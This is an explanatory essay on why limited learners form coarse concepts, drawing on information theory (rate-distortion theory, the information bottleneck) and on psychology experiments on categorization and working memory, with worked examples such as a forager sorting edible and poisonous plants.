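# Abstraction as lossy compression: why limited learners form coarse concepts, and what more computing power changes

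## What does it mean to call a concept a lossy compression?

A lossy compression is a shorter description from which nobody can fully recover the original. Low-quality photographs and maps are examples. Several theories in psychology, statistics and machine learning hold that concepts such as "bird" are also lossy compressions, because a person who classifies a sparrow as a bird keeps some information about it and discards the rest. According to these theories, people form coarse concepts because their memory, computation, experience and means of communication are limited, and the mathematics that engineers developed for telegraph and telephone lines helps to predict which details they lose first. The theories therefore bear on what would happen to concepts in a human or machine learner with much looser limits.

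*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, puts an atom-by-atom description of an apple at about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, the separate numbers needed to specify its exact state. Someone trying to catch the apple as it rolls off a table needs only a handful, mainly its position and momentum. So few are enough because the atoms hold together. Sliding the apple half a metre changes every atom's coordinates by the same amount, so one position can represent them all. Position and momentum don't help someone decide whether to eat the apple, but the label "apple" gives them most of the information they need.

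These short descriptions compress different things. Position and momentum summarise the state of a single object and leave out what its atoms are doing. The label groups many objects and leaves out what distinguishes one apple from another, as everyday concepts do. Grouping need not lose information. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes how a learner can remember the group plus the ways in which each member differs from it. Information is lost when the learner drops those differences too. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of "bird", which covers thousands of species and still conveys feathers, eggs and flight. Penguins do not fly, so a person who relies on the word will sometimes be wrong.

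A summary can be short and still be useless. In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Dennett compares the centre of gravity with a point he made up, the "lost sock center", which is the middle of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. Each point takes three numbers to state, but physicists use centres of gravity constantly and nobody has any use for the lost sock center. Dennett considers centres of gravity real because they are good abstract objects. Information theory gives a way to measure how good a summary is, once someone has decided what the summary is for.

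### Bits, rate and distortion

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) described the basic problem of communication as reproducing at one point, "either exactly or approximately", a message selected at another. He measured information in bits, where one bit is the amount that a device with two stable positions can store. Three such devices have eight possible combinations of positions, so identifying one of eight equally likely things takes three bits.

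When the possibilities are not equally likely, the average number of bits is smaller, and entropy gives that average. For outcomes with probabilities p, entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. It is zero when the outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads seven times in eight has an entropy of 0.54 bits because its result is easier to predict.

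The mutual information between two variables is the average number of bits by which knowing one reduces the entropy of the other. The rate of a representation is its mutual information with the input, or the number of bits it keeps about the input. Its distortion is how severe the errors are, on average, when you use it in place of the input.

Bates and Jacobs (2020), in *Efficient Data Compression in Perception and Perceptual Memory*, illustrate unequal costs with edible and poisonous plants. Mistaking one edible plant for another does little harm, while mistaking a poisonous plant for an edible one may kill. Put numbers on this by supposing that a forager meets eight species equally often, four of them edible. The forager could remember each plant in any of these ways:

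| What the forager remembers | Rate (bits kept) | Bits about edibility | Wrong guesses of species | Wrong guesses of edibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The species | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One of four families, each all edible or all poisonous | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| "Edible" or "poisonous" | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 0 |
| "Broad-leaved" (three of four edible) or "narrow-leaved" (one of four edible) | 1 | 0.19 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
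| "Plant" | 0 | 0 | 7/8 | 1/2 |

Each rate is log₂ of the number of items minus the average, across items, of log₂ of the size of the item's group. Shani and colleagues use this formula for human categories. Eight items in two groups of four have a rate of 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The last two columns show distortion under two different definitions of error.

Sorting by edibility and sorting by leaf shape keep exactly the same number of bits, and the forager misnames the species equally often with either. They differ in quality only when the penalty for an error depends on what is safe to eat. This dependence is a weakness in the bare claim that concepts are lossy compressions, because almost any grouping is a good compression under some set of penalties. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, point out that the standard theory takes the distortion measure as given,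 and that an arbitrary choice of measure is an arbitrary choice of which features matter. Their own method compresses an input while keeping information about a second variable, which somebody still has to choose. In the column for bits about edibility, that variable is edibility.

Capacity is an upper limit on the rate at which a channel can carry information. Shannon gives the example of a teletype with 32 symbols, each able to carry five bits. If it sends n symbols a second, its capacity is 5n bits a second, but it may actually carry much less. Storage capacity is also a limit, so raising it lets a learner use a finer description but doesn't require one.

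### Losing detail without losing what matters

Lossless compression exploits regularities. Telegraph operators sent E, the most common letter in English, as a single dot, the shortest signal. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is about half redundant, so a good code can shrink a text to roughly half its length and still recover every letter. But the average length of a lossless code can't be less than the entropy of the source, so any shorter code must lose some information.

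Practical compression often combines lossless and lossy methods. Bates and Jacobs explain that an MP3 file needs roughly a tenth of the bits of the uncompressed sound, partly because it exploits regularities in the waveform and partly because it drops differences between frequencies that the human ear can barely detect.

Whether a compression counts as lossy thus depends on which information one wants to recover. Tishby and colleagues observe that a transcript of speech has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave, yet keeps all the information about the words. The same transcript would be nearly useless for recognising the speaker's voice.

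Statisticians call a summary that loses nothing relevant a sufficient statistic. A summary is sufficient for a target if, once you know the summary, the full data add no information about the target. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times to find out whether it is biased. There are 1,024 possible sequences but only eleven possible counts of heads. If the tosses are independent, the count contains all the information about the bias that the sequence does.

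The full data are always sufficient, but the minimal sufficient statistic is more interesting because you can compute it from any other sufficient statistic. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) describes it as the coarsest grouping of the input that loses no information about the target. For a forager who cares about edibility, the species, the family and the label "edible" or "poisonous" are all sufficient, and the label is minimal. Leaf shape is not sufficient, so using it as the summary sacrifices accuracy.

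Exact sufficiency is hard to achieve. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that, outside one well-behaved class of probability distributions, a sufficient statistic grows with the sample. A learner with fixed storage will eventually run out of room for it and have to use an approximation. Everyday concepts are probably approximations too.

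This difference affects what extra capacity could change. A better memory would help a forager who has been relying on leaf shape, because a finer description would prevent one bad guess in four. It would not help a forager who cares only about edibility and already has the one-bit label. If that forager starts to care about taste, however, the label is no longer sufficient and spare memory becomes useful.

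### Four kinds of scarcity

"Limited capacity" can refer to a shortage of at least four things, which people often conflate when arguing about abstraction. Storage is how much a learner can retain, computation is how many operations it can carry out, training data are the experience it learns from, and bandwidth is how fast information can pass between learners or between parts of one learner.

The psychologist Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, attributes much of human intelligence to limits on time, computation and communication. Because their lives are short, people learn from less than a million hours of experience. They need language and teaching because no one can copy the contents of one brain into another. Machines face these limits in a different form or not at all. The language model GPT-3 trained on more than 400 billion tokens (words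 or pieces of words), which Griffiths equates to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech, and engineers can copy what one machine has learned into another.

Storage is a separate limit, as one of Griffiths's examples shows. A solver can unscramble any Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves, but the shortest solutions form a gigantic lookup table with little structure. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences that fit in a short booklet. A machine with a fast processor but a small memory could not hold the table either, so it would have to search for each solution afresh or use a similar set of stored sequences.

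More computing power eases some of these shortages more than others. It can partly replace storage. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a technique for training neural networks that stores only some of the intermediate results and recalculates the others when needed, which cuts memory use by up to a factor of five with 20% more computation. This works because the network still holds what it needs to recalculate the missing results. More computation can't recover information that has been lost, such as a face a witness has forgotten, unless some other record of it survives.

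Bandwidth has lagged behind processing speed. Gholami and colleagues report that over 20 years, the peak computing speed of server hardware rose 60,000-fold, while the rate at which memory delivers data rose 100-fold and the speed of links between chips only 30-fold. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) still calls the resulting "memory wall" a perennial challenge, and adds that delays and limited bandwidth between chips dominate when a model runs across many chips. So even a very powerful machine may benefit from sending short summaries between its parts.

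It is easier to measure how far extra computation can make up for limited training data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the computation used to train language models grows fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by 3%. They fixed the training text at 200 million tokens and asked how much unlimited computation could improve predictions. Under the usual recipe, larger models and more passes over the text eventually made predictions worse, because the models fitted the training text too closely. A much stronger penalty on large weights prevented this, and prediction error then fell steadily with model size, but towards a limit above zero. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered that limit. The best combination of these methods matched what the usual recipe would achieve with 5.17 times as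 much text.

That gain is substantial but finite. The floors are extrapolations from models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, and a better recipe might lower them again. Still, a learner with unlimited computation but little data may need to lump cases together because it has seen too few of each.

### What could happen to the concept "apple"

A learner with far more of these resources than any person might still keep concepts at about the human scale. The researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis suggests this. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that disputes the hypothesis, summarises it as the claim that some compact summaries capture what is relevant for prediction so well that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on them. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* defends the weaker claim that learners converge when they have similar environments and pressures.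 Its author would expect aliens to arrive at arithmetic and solid objects, but would expect "apple" and "money" mainly from aliens who had studied Earth.

Or the learner might refine its concepts. Where a person has "apple", it might have a separate concept for each variety at each stage of ripeness, and distinguish a bruise on one side from a bruise on the other. It would still group things, but into smaller groups. Bates and Jacobs describe a model of decision-making in which an agent with little capacity to transmit information must treat many states of the world as the same, while one with enough capacity can pick the best action for each state.

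The remaining possibility is that the learner uses no coarse summaries at all. The classic example is Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that calculates the whole future from the exact present. According to *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), the demon needs the laws of nature, the data and the computation. A learner that gained only computing power would still lack the data. The essay also argues that Laplace meant the demon as a foil for his real subject, the human ignorance that makes probability necessary.

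Griffiths gives a more modest version, in which a planner with enough computation doesn't need subgoals and can plan all the way to the final goal. In his account, this is why Go experts find some AI moves alien, since those moves are explained only by a small expected advantage many steps later and not by any intermediate aim.

People disagree about whether such a learner would be missing anything. In *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagines Martians who predict human behaviour by Laplace's method and never think of people as having beliefs. He argues that they would miss objective patterns in human behaviour, which an observer can see and use to make predictions only by describing people in terms of beliefs and aims.

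## How does limited capacity produce categories?

An exact value of a continuous quantity, such as a person's height, takes infinitely many binary digits, so a real channel, which has finite capacity, cannot transmit it. In the last part of his 1948 paper, Shannon pointed out that in practice nobody wants exact transmission, and he addressed how many bits are enough for a given tolerance. His answer grew into rate-distortion theory, the starting point for the argument that limited capacity produces categories.

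### The fewest bits for a given error

Let x be something that a learner meets, such as a plant, and let x̂ ("x-hat") be the summary that the learner uses in its place. X and X̂ are the variables that take these values. The theory needs the following ingredients:

- p(x) is how often x occurs.
- p(x̂|x) is the probability that the learner uses the summary x̂ when it meets x. This rule is the encoder, and it is the only thing the learner gets to choose.
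- d(x, x̂) is the cost of using x̂ in place of x. Its average is the distortion.
- I(X;X̂) is the mutual information between things and summaries, which is the rate.

The rate-distortion function R(D) is the lowest rate that any encoder can achieve while keeping the distortion at or below D:

R(D) = min I(X;X̂), over all encoders with average d(x, x̂) ≤ D

Shannon proved that if a channel's capacity is at least R(D), some code can get the distortion as close to D as you like, and that no code can if the capacity is smaller.

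The best codes can make far fewer errors than the obvious method. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluating R(D). Lossy Source-Channel separation* gives the example of compressing 100 fair coin tosses into 50 bits. Storing half the tosses and guessing the rest gets 25% of all the tosses wrong on average. For long sequences, the theoretical minimum at half a bit per toss is 11%. The notes also show that a good summary needn't resemble any actual case. For a coin that seldom lands heads, the best stored sequences contain even fewer heads than the sequences the coin typically produces.

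### Each extra bit buys less

Suppose that adults' heights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm, so that their variance is 100 cm². Someone who keeps no information about individuals should guess the average every time, and the mean squared error will be 100. For a bell curve, the rate-distortion function is

R(D) = ½ log₂(variance/D)

so each extra bit divides the squared error by four. One bit per person brings it down to 25, two bits to 6.25 and three to about 1.6. The first bit removes 75 units of error, the second about 19 and the third fewer than 5. If a bit costs as much as 10 units of error, it makes sense to buy about two. After that, the price of a bit has to fall to a quarter to justify each additional one.

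The MIT notes prove that no distribution needs more bits than a bell curve with the same variance. They also prove that, once the error is small, the fourfold rule holds approximately for a wide range of continuous distributions. Extra capacity therefore keeps improving a description of a continuous quantity, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

However, this formula describes blurring rather than sorting into categories. At one bit per person, the best encoder behaves like an instrument that outputs three-quarters of each person's deviation from the average, plus a random error of about 4 cm. Labelling each person separately as "tall" or "short" also takes one bit, but leaves a squared error of about 36 instead of 25. Approaching 25 requires encoding many people's heights together. So a capacity limit guarantees that some detail will be lost, but whether the result looks like a set of categories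 depends on how much different errors matter and on which responses are available.

### One response for two tasks

Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, apply the theory to choosing actions. Here x is the task that an agent faces, and an action a takes the place of the summary. Instead of a cost d there is a score U(x, a). The agent maximises

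average U(x, a) − T × I(X;A)

where T = 1/β is the price of information and β is the trade-off parameter. High β means cheap capacity. The capacity in question is for transmission, from what the agent observes to what it does.

In their simplest example, two tasks come up equally often. One specialist action scores 1 in the first task and 0 in the second, and another does the reverse. A compromise action scores 0.7 in both. The agent needs one bit of information to always pick the right specialist, because it must find out which of the two tasks it faces, but it needs no information to always pick the compromise.

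The agent can also economise by using the specialists and tolerating some mistakes. The best way to do so is to pick the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + 1). After paying for information, this policy is worth

T ln((e^(1/T) + 1)/2)

while the compromise is worth 0.7 at any price. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, T is the price of 1.44 bits, and a single bit costs 0.69T.

| Price T | β | Right specialist chosen | Bits used by specialists | Net worth of specialists | Better policy |
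|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | very high | 100% | 1 | 1 | specialists |
| 0.25 | 4 | 98% | 0.87 | 0.83 | specialists |
| 0.40 | 2.5 | 92% | 0.61 | 0.75 | specialists |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 86% | 0.42 | 0.70 | nearly tied |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.16 | 0.62 | compromise |

The two policies tie when T is about 0.55. Just below that value, the agent still picks the right specialist 86% of the time. Just above it, the agent gives the same response to both tasks, so they form a single category in its behaviour.

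The jump is so sudden because the agent is penalised for each bit of information it uses, rather than limited to a fixed number of bits. With a fixed limit of 0.2 bits, it would do best to use the compromise about half the time and the specialists otherwise, and its behaviour would change smoothly as the limit rose. At the penalty where the jump occurs, all such mixtures are equally good. Genewein and Braun's simulation passes through one in which the two specialists and the compromise are equally common.

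### Calculating the best summaries

Shannon had already found the general form of the solution, in which the probability of a match falls exponentially with its cost. He thought it was of little value because it was so hard to evaluate. In 1972, Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently published a practical procedure. It works as follows:

1. Start with a guess at p(x̂), the overall frequency of each summary. Give every candidate some probability.
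2. For each x, set p(x̂|x) = p(x̂) e^(−βd(x, x̂))/Z(x), where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Common summaries and cheap mistakes get more weight.
3. Recalculate the overall frequencies as p(x̂) = Σ p(x) p(x̂|x).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Cases come to share summaries because step 2 favors summaries that are already common. A summary that serves many cases acceptably becomes more frequent in step 3, so using it for each of those cases takes less capacity in the next round.

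The two-task example shows this, using scores instead of costs. If the agent starts with equal weight on all actions, each round multiplies the frequency of each specialist by a number proportional to (e^β + 1)/2 and that of the compromise by a number proportional to e^(0.7β). At β = 1 these are 1.86 and 2.01, so the compromise gains about 8% on the specialists every round until it has taken over. At β = 4 they are 27.8 and 16.4, and the specialists take over quickly. Near β = 1.8 the two are almost equal, and the procedure takes a very long time to settle. Physicists call this critical slowing down, and *The Dual Information Bottleneck* (2020) describes the same effect in a related method wherever the number of categories is about to change.

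The procedure always finds the best encoder for a given list of candidate summaries, but as Tishby and colleagues stress, it doesn't choose the list. It also takes a lot of computation. Genewein and Braun point out that it involves scoring every action in every situation, and that their framework doesn't count the computation needed to find the shared frequencies p(a). An agent that could do all these calculations could look up the best action for each task. The theory is therefore better at describing which categories suit a limited agent than at explaining how such an agent finds them.

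### How categories split

The information bottleneck replaces the cost function with a second variable, Y, that the learner wants to predict. For a forager, X might be the species of a plant and Y whether it is edible. The method minimises

I(X̂;X) − β I(X̂;Y)

so the learner pays for each bit it keeps about the plant and earns β for each bit it learns about edibility. Tishby and colleagues found that the solution has the same exponential form as before, with a particular cost in place of d(x, x̂):

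Σ p(y|x) log [p(y|x)/p(y|x̂)], summed over the values of y

This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much worse your predictions of y become when you know only the summary x̂. It is zero when x and x̂ give the same predictions. The iteration has an extra step that recalculates what each summary predicts, so the summaries themselves can now change. Because they can change, the procedure may converge to a solution that isn't the best one.

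When β is zero, the best solution puts everything into a single category, and this remains true for a while as β rises. A summary can't contain more information about edibility than it does about the plant, so nothing is worth remembering until β exceeds 1, and weak clues need a much higher β. For example, the forager who can see only leaf shape needs one bit to remember it, and that bit provides just 0.19 bits of information about edibility. A vague memory of the shape is slightly more efficient, but it never provides more than a quarter of a bit about edibility for each bit kept. This forager should therefore treat all plants alike until β reaches 4.

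Richer data produces a series of such thresholds. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020) quotes an exact result for when X and Y both follow bell curves. The learner starts to track a feature of X at β = 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the share of that feature's variance that remains once you know Y. If knowing Y removes half the variance, the learner starts to track the feature at β = 2, and if it removes a tenth, at β = 10. As the limit on capacity loosens, β rises and the learner picks up more features, starting with those most closely related to what it is trying to predict.

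When X consists of separate items, categories divide at the thresholds. *Critical Slowing Down Near Topological Transitions in Rate-Distortion Problems* (2021) describes the corresponding points in rate-distortion theory as bifurcations, where the number of solutions to the equations changes.

How sudden a split looks depends on whether items can belong partly to several categories. Tishby and colleagues' method allows this, and new categories start out identical and gradually diverge as β rises. The learner's predictions therefore change gradually, even though the number of categories jumps. *Pareto-optimal data compression for binary classification tasks* (Tegmark and Wu, 2019) studies a version in which each item must belong to exactly one category. In that version, the best solution jumps from one grouping to another at the critical values, and the groupings in between are never optimal.

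### What stays merged when bits are cheap

Some categories stay whole however high β is. Tishby and colleagues write that very high β pushes a learner towards arbitrarily detailed descriptions, but this applies only to details that make a difference to Y. If only edibility matters, splitting edible plants by leaf shape is never worthwhile.

Genewein and Braun have a neat example of this with actions. An agent colours in cells on a three-by-three grid, and each of three tasks rewards different patterns:

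- In task 1, the score is the number of coloured cells, but at least one row and one column must stay white. The best possible score is 4, and nine patterns achieve it.
- In task 2, any pattern with exactly four coloured cells scores 4. There are 126 of them, including the nine that are best in task 1.
- In task 3, a pattern with an even number of coloured cells scores that number, so the best patterns colour eight cells and score 8.

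At β = 0.1, the agent uses the nine patterns from task 1 for everything, although they score only 4 in task 3. At β = 10, it treats task 3 separately and scores the full 8. If the tasks are equally common, the equations imply that this split occurs at β = ¼ ln 2, or about 0.17. The agent still responds to tasks 1 and 2 in the same way. It ignores the other 117 patterns that would do equally well in task 2, because using them would make its actions depend on the task without improving its score. Separating task 3 from the other two takes 0.92 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for telling all three apart.

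This result requires a penalty for using information, though the penalty can be as small as you like. Without one, using special patterns for task 2 neither helps nor hurts the agent, so some policies with two categories tie for the top score with others that have three. A learner with unlimited capacity and no penalty might therefore have coarse or fine categories, depending on its history or on how its designers built it.

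Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, get a definite answer by adding a second step. They first find all the groupings that predict Y as well as possible, then pick the one with the lowest entropy. The result is the minimal sufficient statistic, which is what the bottleneck should produce as β goes to infinity. But the second step reflects a preference for brevity, and someone without that preference has no reason to take it. You also can't reverse the steps, because the grouping with the lowest entropy overall puts everything in one category and is useless for predicting Y.

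Exact ties are also easily broken. In the two-task example, a compromise that scored 0.99 would lose to the specialists once β passed about 69, and one that scored 0.999 would last until β reached about 690. Only a compromise that scored exactly 1 would survive however large β became. Two real apples probably differ slightly in almost anything a learner might want to predict, such as how long they will keep. For a learner with ample capacity, the categories most likely to last are those whose members are interchangeable for its purposes, and there may be fewer of these than people have words for.

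More computing power doesn't guarantee that a learner can get more information. Genewein and Braun mention that noisy observations also limit the mutual information, so a fast machine with a bad camera would still have to treat different things alike.

### Maps with adjustable detail

Later work in robotics used these ideas to draw maps. *Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints* (Larsson, Braun and Tsiotras, 2017) extended the theory from single choices to sequences of moves. Its agent crosses a four-by-four grid with obstacles. Besides moving, the agent can switch between individual cells and blocks of four. The designers supplied the blocks, and the agent's resources determine how it uses them.

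Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras (2019), in *Q-Search Trees*, let the agent's resources determine the map itself. Their maps are quadtrees, which divide a square into quarters and can divide each quarter again. The algorithm applies the bottleneck formula to these trees and keeps a division only if the information it provides is worth the extra bits. It has to look several levels ahead, because a greedy algorithm that evaluated each division on its own would stop too early. For example, if each quarter of a square is half full of obstacles, the first division provides no information about where they are, but a second one might locate them all.

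The same three authors used such maps to plan routes in *Information-Theoretic Abstractions for Planning in Agents with Computational Constraints* (2020), and proved that the route improves steadily as the map becomes more detailed. Their most recent treatment, *A Dual Approach for Hierarchical Information-Theoretic Tree Abstractions* (2025), compares weighting information with requiring a fixed amount of it. The two approaches aren't equivalent for trees, because the best map changes in jumps as β rises, and for some requirements no value of β gives the best map. A map can't fill such gaps the way the agent with two tasks could by mixing its policies, because each square is either divided or left whole.

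### Who chooses the costs?

All these results take the scores as given, and small changes to them can reverse the conclusion. If the compromise scored 0.9 instead of 0.7, the agent would merge the two tasks at any information penalty above about 0.14, instead of only above 0.55. If the compromise scored 0.5, the agent would never prefer it. The agent's capacity is the same in each case. So when someone lumps two things together, you can always explain it by saying that information is hard for them to process, or that the difference doesn't matter much to them.

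The information bottleneck leaves less room for such explanations, because the cost function follows once someone has picked Y. But Chechik and Tishby (2002), in *Extracting relevant structures with side information*, acknowledge that the same data often contain several valid structures. You can sort documents by subject or by style, and proteins by structure or by function. They tried to separate messages from two online discussion groups, one about IBM-compatible hardware and the other about Macs, without giving the algorithm any labels. The ordinary bottleneck got about 55% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to about 63% when they gave the algorithm outside information about what was relevant, using a set of science messages as an example of structure to ignore.

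Measuring relevance in bits is a choice too. According to *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), the original motivation was intuitive, and the connection to a standard coding problem came later. In that problem, the penalty for a prediction depends only on how much probability it gave to the true outcome. A forager who was 90% sure that a poisonous plant was edible would receive the same penalty as one who was 90% sure that an edible plant was poisonous. Anyone who cares more about avoiding poison than about missing a meal needs a different loss function, and may need different categories.

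The theory makes predictions that could turn out wrong only when the seriousness of each error is determined independently of the categories the theory is supposed to explain. It then predicts which distinctions should disappear first as capacity shrinks, and in what order they should return as it grows. Shannon thought that for speech and music, the ear and brain implicitly determine several measures of how serious errors are, and that enough experiments could in principle reveal them. One of his examples was the fraction of words a listener misunderstands. Psychologists can measure which confusions matter to people, then check whether those are the ones people avoid when memory or time is short.

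## Do human concepts show the mark of limited memory and time?

Some psychologists explain behaviour as the best use of limited mental resources, an approach they call resource rationality. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best strategy as the one, out of all those a brain can carry out, with the highest value of

average usefulness of the result − average cost of the time and effort it takes

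Someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from might take the second, which pays between $5.50 and $9.75, without looking at the other five. One of those could be better, but checking takes time. Lieder and Griffiths think people get good strategies for most decisions from evolution, childhood development and practice, rather than by calculating the best strategy on the spot, which could easily take more effort than it saves.

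To apply the idea, a researcher describes the problem people are solving, assumes what operations the mind can perform and what resources each one uses, and derives the best strategy. The researcher then compares the predictions with what people do and, if the two don't match, revises the assumptions and tries again.

That last step is a problem because a researcher who can keep changing the assumed limits can make almost any behaviour look optimal. In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Bates, Sims and Jacobs complain that researchers assume scarce time when they study decisions, scarce memory when they study memory and scarce attention when they study attention. They warn that this freedom may lead to "just-so" theorising, and propose using the same limit in every case: the capacity to transmit information, measured in bits.

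Lieder and Griffiths reply that they assume optimality to generate hypotheses and don't claim that people are optimal. They accept that a successful prediction shows only that the assumption is useful, and they agree that researchers should measure the limits. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it makes a good fit weak evidence if someone adjusted the model's penalties to get it. Researchers who measure capacity in bits must still choose the penalties for errors, so experiments are most informative when the experimenter controls what is common or important before anyone responds.

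### Memory as a message to yourself

Bates, Sims and Jacobs treat visual working memory, which briefly holds what you have just seen, as a channel for sending a message to your future self, and they use rate-distortion theory to predict how the message will degrade. In an example from *Efficient Data Compression Leads to Categorical Bias in Perception and Perceptual Memory* (Bates and Jacobs, 2019), a person sees a red apple, later remembers only that it was an apple, and later still only that it was a fruit.

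They simulated two possible reasons for this drift. In one simulation, the things to remember clustered around two values. In the other, all values were equally common, but mistaking a member of one category for a member of the other was heavily penalized. Either one was enough to produce the drift. At low capacity, memories of different items in a category became almost identical, while at high capacity they stayed close to the true values.

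Bates and Jacobs describe an experiment they ran with Lerch and Sims to test whether people take advantage of some values being more common than others. People had to remember pictures of plants that differed in leaf width. For some participants the widths followed a bell curve, and for others all widths were equally common. Those who saw the bell curve gave more correct answers, as the theory predicts. If the bell curve's standard deviation is a sixth of the full range of widths, a memory with the same number of bits can have less than half the mean squared error it would have if all widths were equally common. But people who saw the bell curve could also do better by storing widths the same way as the other group and guessing near the average when unsure, so the result doesn't prove that they changed how they store widths.

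People allocate memory by importance as well as frequency. In *Strategic allocation of working memory resource*, Yoo, Klyszejko and colleagues (2018) asked people to remember the locations of four targets, then tested them on one after a delay. Some targets were more likely to be tested than others. People devoted more memory to the likelier targets, but the difference in memory was smaller than the difference in probability.

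Dividing memory in exact proportion to the probabilities would usually produce a larger average error, because each extra bit reduces the error by less than the one before. Under the bell-curve formula from the previous section, a target that is four times as likely to come up as another should get only one more bit. Yoo and colleagues found that a model that minimises the average error explains their results well.

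*No effect of monetary reward in a visual working memory task* (2023) found that people did not remember more when more money was at stake. This fits a fixed memory limit better than one people can raise with effort, since they would have reason to raise it for a larger reward. However, the payments may not have been worth the effort.

Xu, Sahakian and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial statistical learning of task relevance, rather than stimulus prevalence*, found that recall improved when people learned which places mattered for the task, but not when they learned where stimuli usually appeared. People may therefore adapt their memory mainly to what they need to remember. The leaf experiment did not separate frequency from relevance, because the common widths were also the ones people most often had to remember.

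There is some evidence about how brains might do this. *Rate-distortion theory of neural coding and its implications for working memory* (Jakob and Gershman, 2023) showed how a population of neurons could implement rate-distortion theory, and confirmed a new prediction of the model in recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys.

### Symbols, prototypes and remembered examples

Theorists have long disagreed about what a concept is. Some philosophers think it is an all-or-none symbol with no internal structure. Many psychologists think it is a prototype, a summary of what is typical. Others think people store individual examples, or exemplars, and compare new things with those. Martínez (2024) argues in *The Information-Processing Perspective on Categorization* that a single trade-off between bits and errors produces all three.

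Martínez imagines a world of objects with two measurable features, such as length and weight. The objects form four equally common clusters, each with a bell-curve spread. The table shows how accurately a learner can describe an object with a given number of bits.

| Bits kept per object | Best description | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The average of all objects | 30.6 |
| 1 | One of two groups | under 15 |
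| 2 | One of four clusters | 1.9 |
| 4 | The cluster and a rough position within it | about 0.5 |
| about 12 | Each of 4,000 sampled objects separately | 0 |

At two bits, the best code has exactly four signals. Each signal is all-or-none, as the philosophers say, but the learner interprets it as a prototype, the average of its cluster. Using forty signals unreliably, so that they still carry only two bits, would not improve accuracy.

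Above two bits, no finite set of signals is optimal, and the best description becomes graded. The table's four-bit value comes from applying the bell-curve formula within each cluster. It implies that the third and fourth bits together remove only about 1.5 units of error, compared with nearly 29 for the first two. The finer description also identifies each object's cluster, so a learner with more capacity could still recognise the old categories.

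This result depends on the shape of the clusters. Martínez finds that a finite set of signals can be optimal whatever the rate when features are spread evenly rather than clustered. The model also leaves out computation. Martínez notes that a few signals are much simpler to work with than a continuous range, so a learner with ample storage but a slow processor might have good reason to keep all-or-none concepts.

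People use exemplars when a category has odd members. In 1998, Smith and Minda published an experiment with two categories of seven items, each with six features that were either on or off. In one category, six items had at most one feature on, but the seventh had five. The other category was the reverse. People first put the two odd items in the wrong categories, then gradually learned to classify them correctly. A pure prototype model never classifies them correctly, and a pure exemplar model does so from the start, so Smith and Minda concluded that people switch from prototypes to exemplars.

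Martínez explains the change by an increase in the number of bits available for encoding each item, without a switch. With about one bit, the best code records only whether most features are on, which puts the exceptions in the wrong categories. With more bits, the code can give the exceptions separate signals, and log₂ 14, or about 3.8, bits are enough to distinguish all 14 items. The calculation has no adjustable parameters, but it reproduces only the general pattern of people's answers. Martínez also assumes that practice increases the number of bits, but doesn't measure whether it does.

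### Are learned concepts close to optimal?

In *Optimal compression in human concept learning*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2024) test a similar theory against more detailed data. They define distortion as a weighted average of two errors, one in reconstructing an object's features and one in predicting its category label. As in the information bottleneck, categories split as β rises, and here the splitting continues until every training example has its own prototype. So with a small enough penalty on capacity, this learner remembers each example individually.

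Their first test uses data from a 1994 replication of a classic experiment, in which people learned to classify drawings of rocket ships with four two-valued features (tail, wings, nose and porthole), then classified both familiar and new ships. Imel and Zaslavsky chose β and the weight on labels to fit people's answers, and their best model explained 93% of the variance between ships. It also captured how confidently people classified the most typical member of one category, a ship they had not seen in training.

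In the second test, people classified 16 ellipses that differed in brightness and shape. Imel and Zaslavsky's best model explains 82% of the variance, while two older models explain more than 99%. They argue that their model is still better because it has fewer adjustable parameters. They compare the models using the Akaike information criterion, which adds two points for each parameter, with lower scores being better. Their model scores 18.58 and the better of the older models scores 86.6. But because the older model fits better, it would need more than 34 extra parameters to score 68 points worse. That many parameters would be absurd for 16 ellipses, so the scores probably aren't comparable.

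The third test uses six tasks that Shepard and colleagues devised in 1961, each of which divides the same objects into two categories in a different way. When β is raised gradually, as a stand-in for practice, the model reproduces most of people's order of difficulty. The exception is the second task, where membership depends on a particular combination of two features. People find it easier than the next three, but the model doesn't predict this. People may be noticing a simple rule that a code based on averages cannot use.

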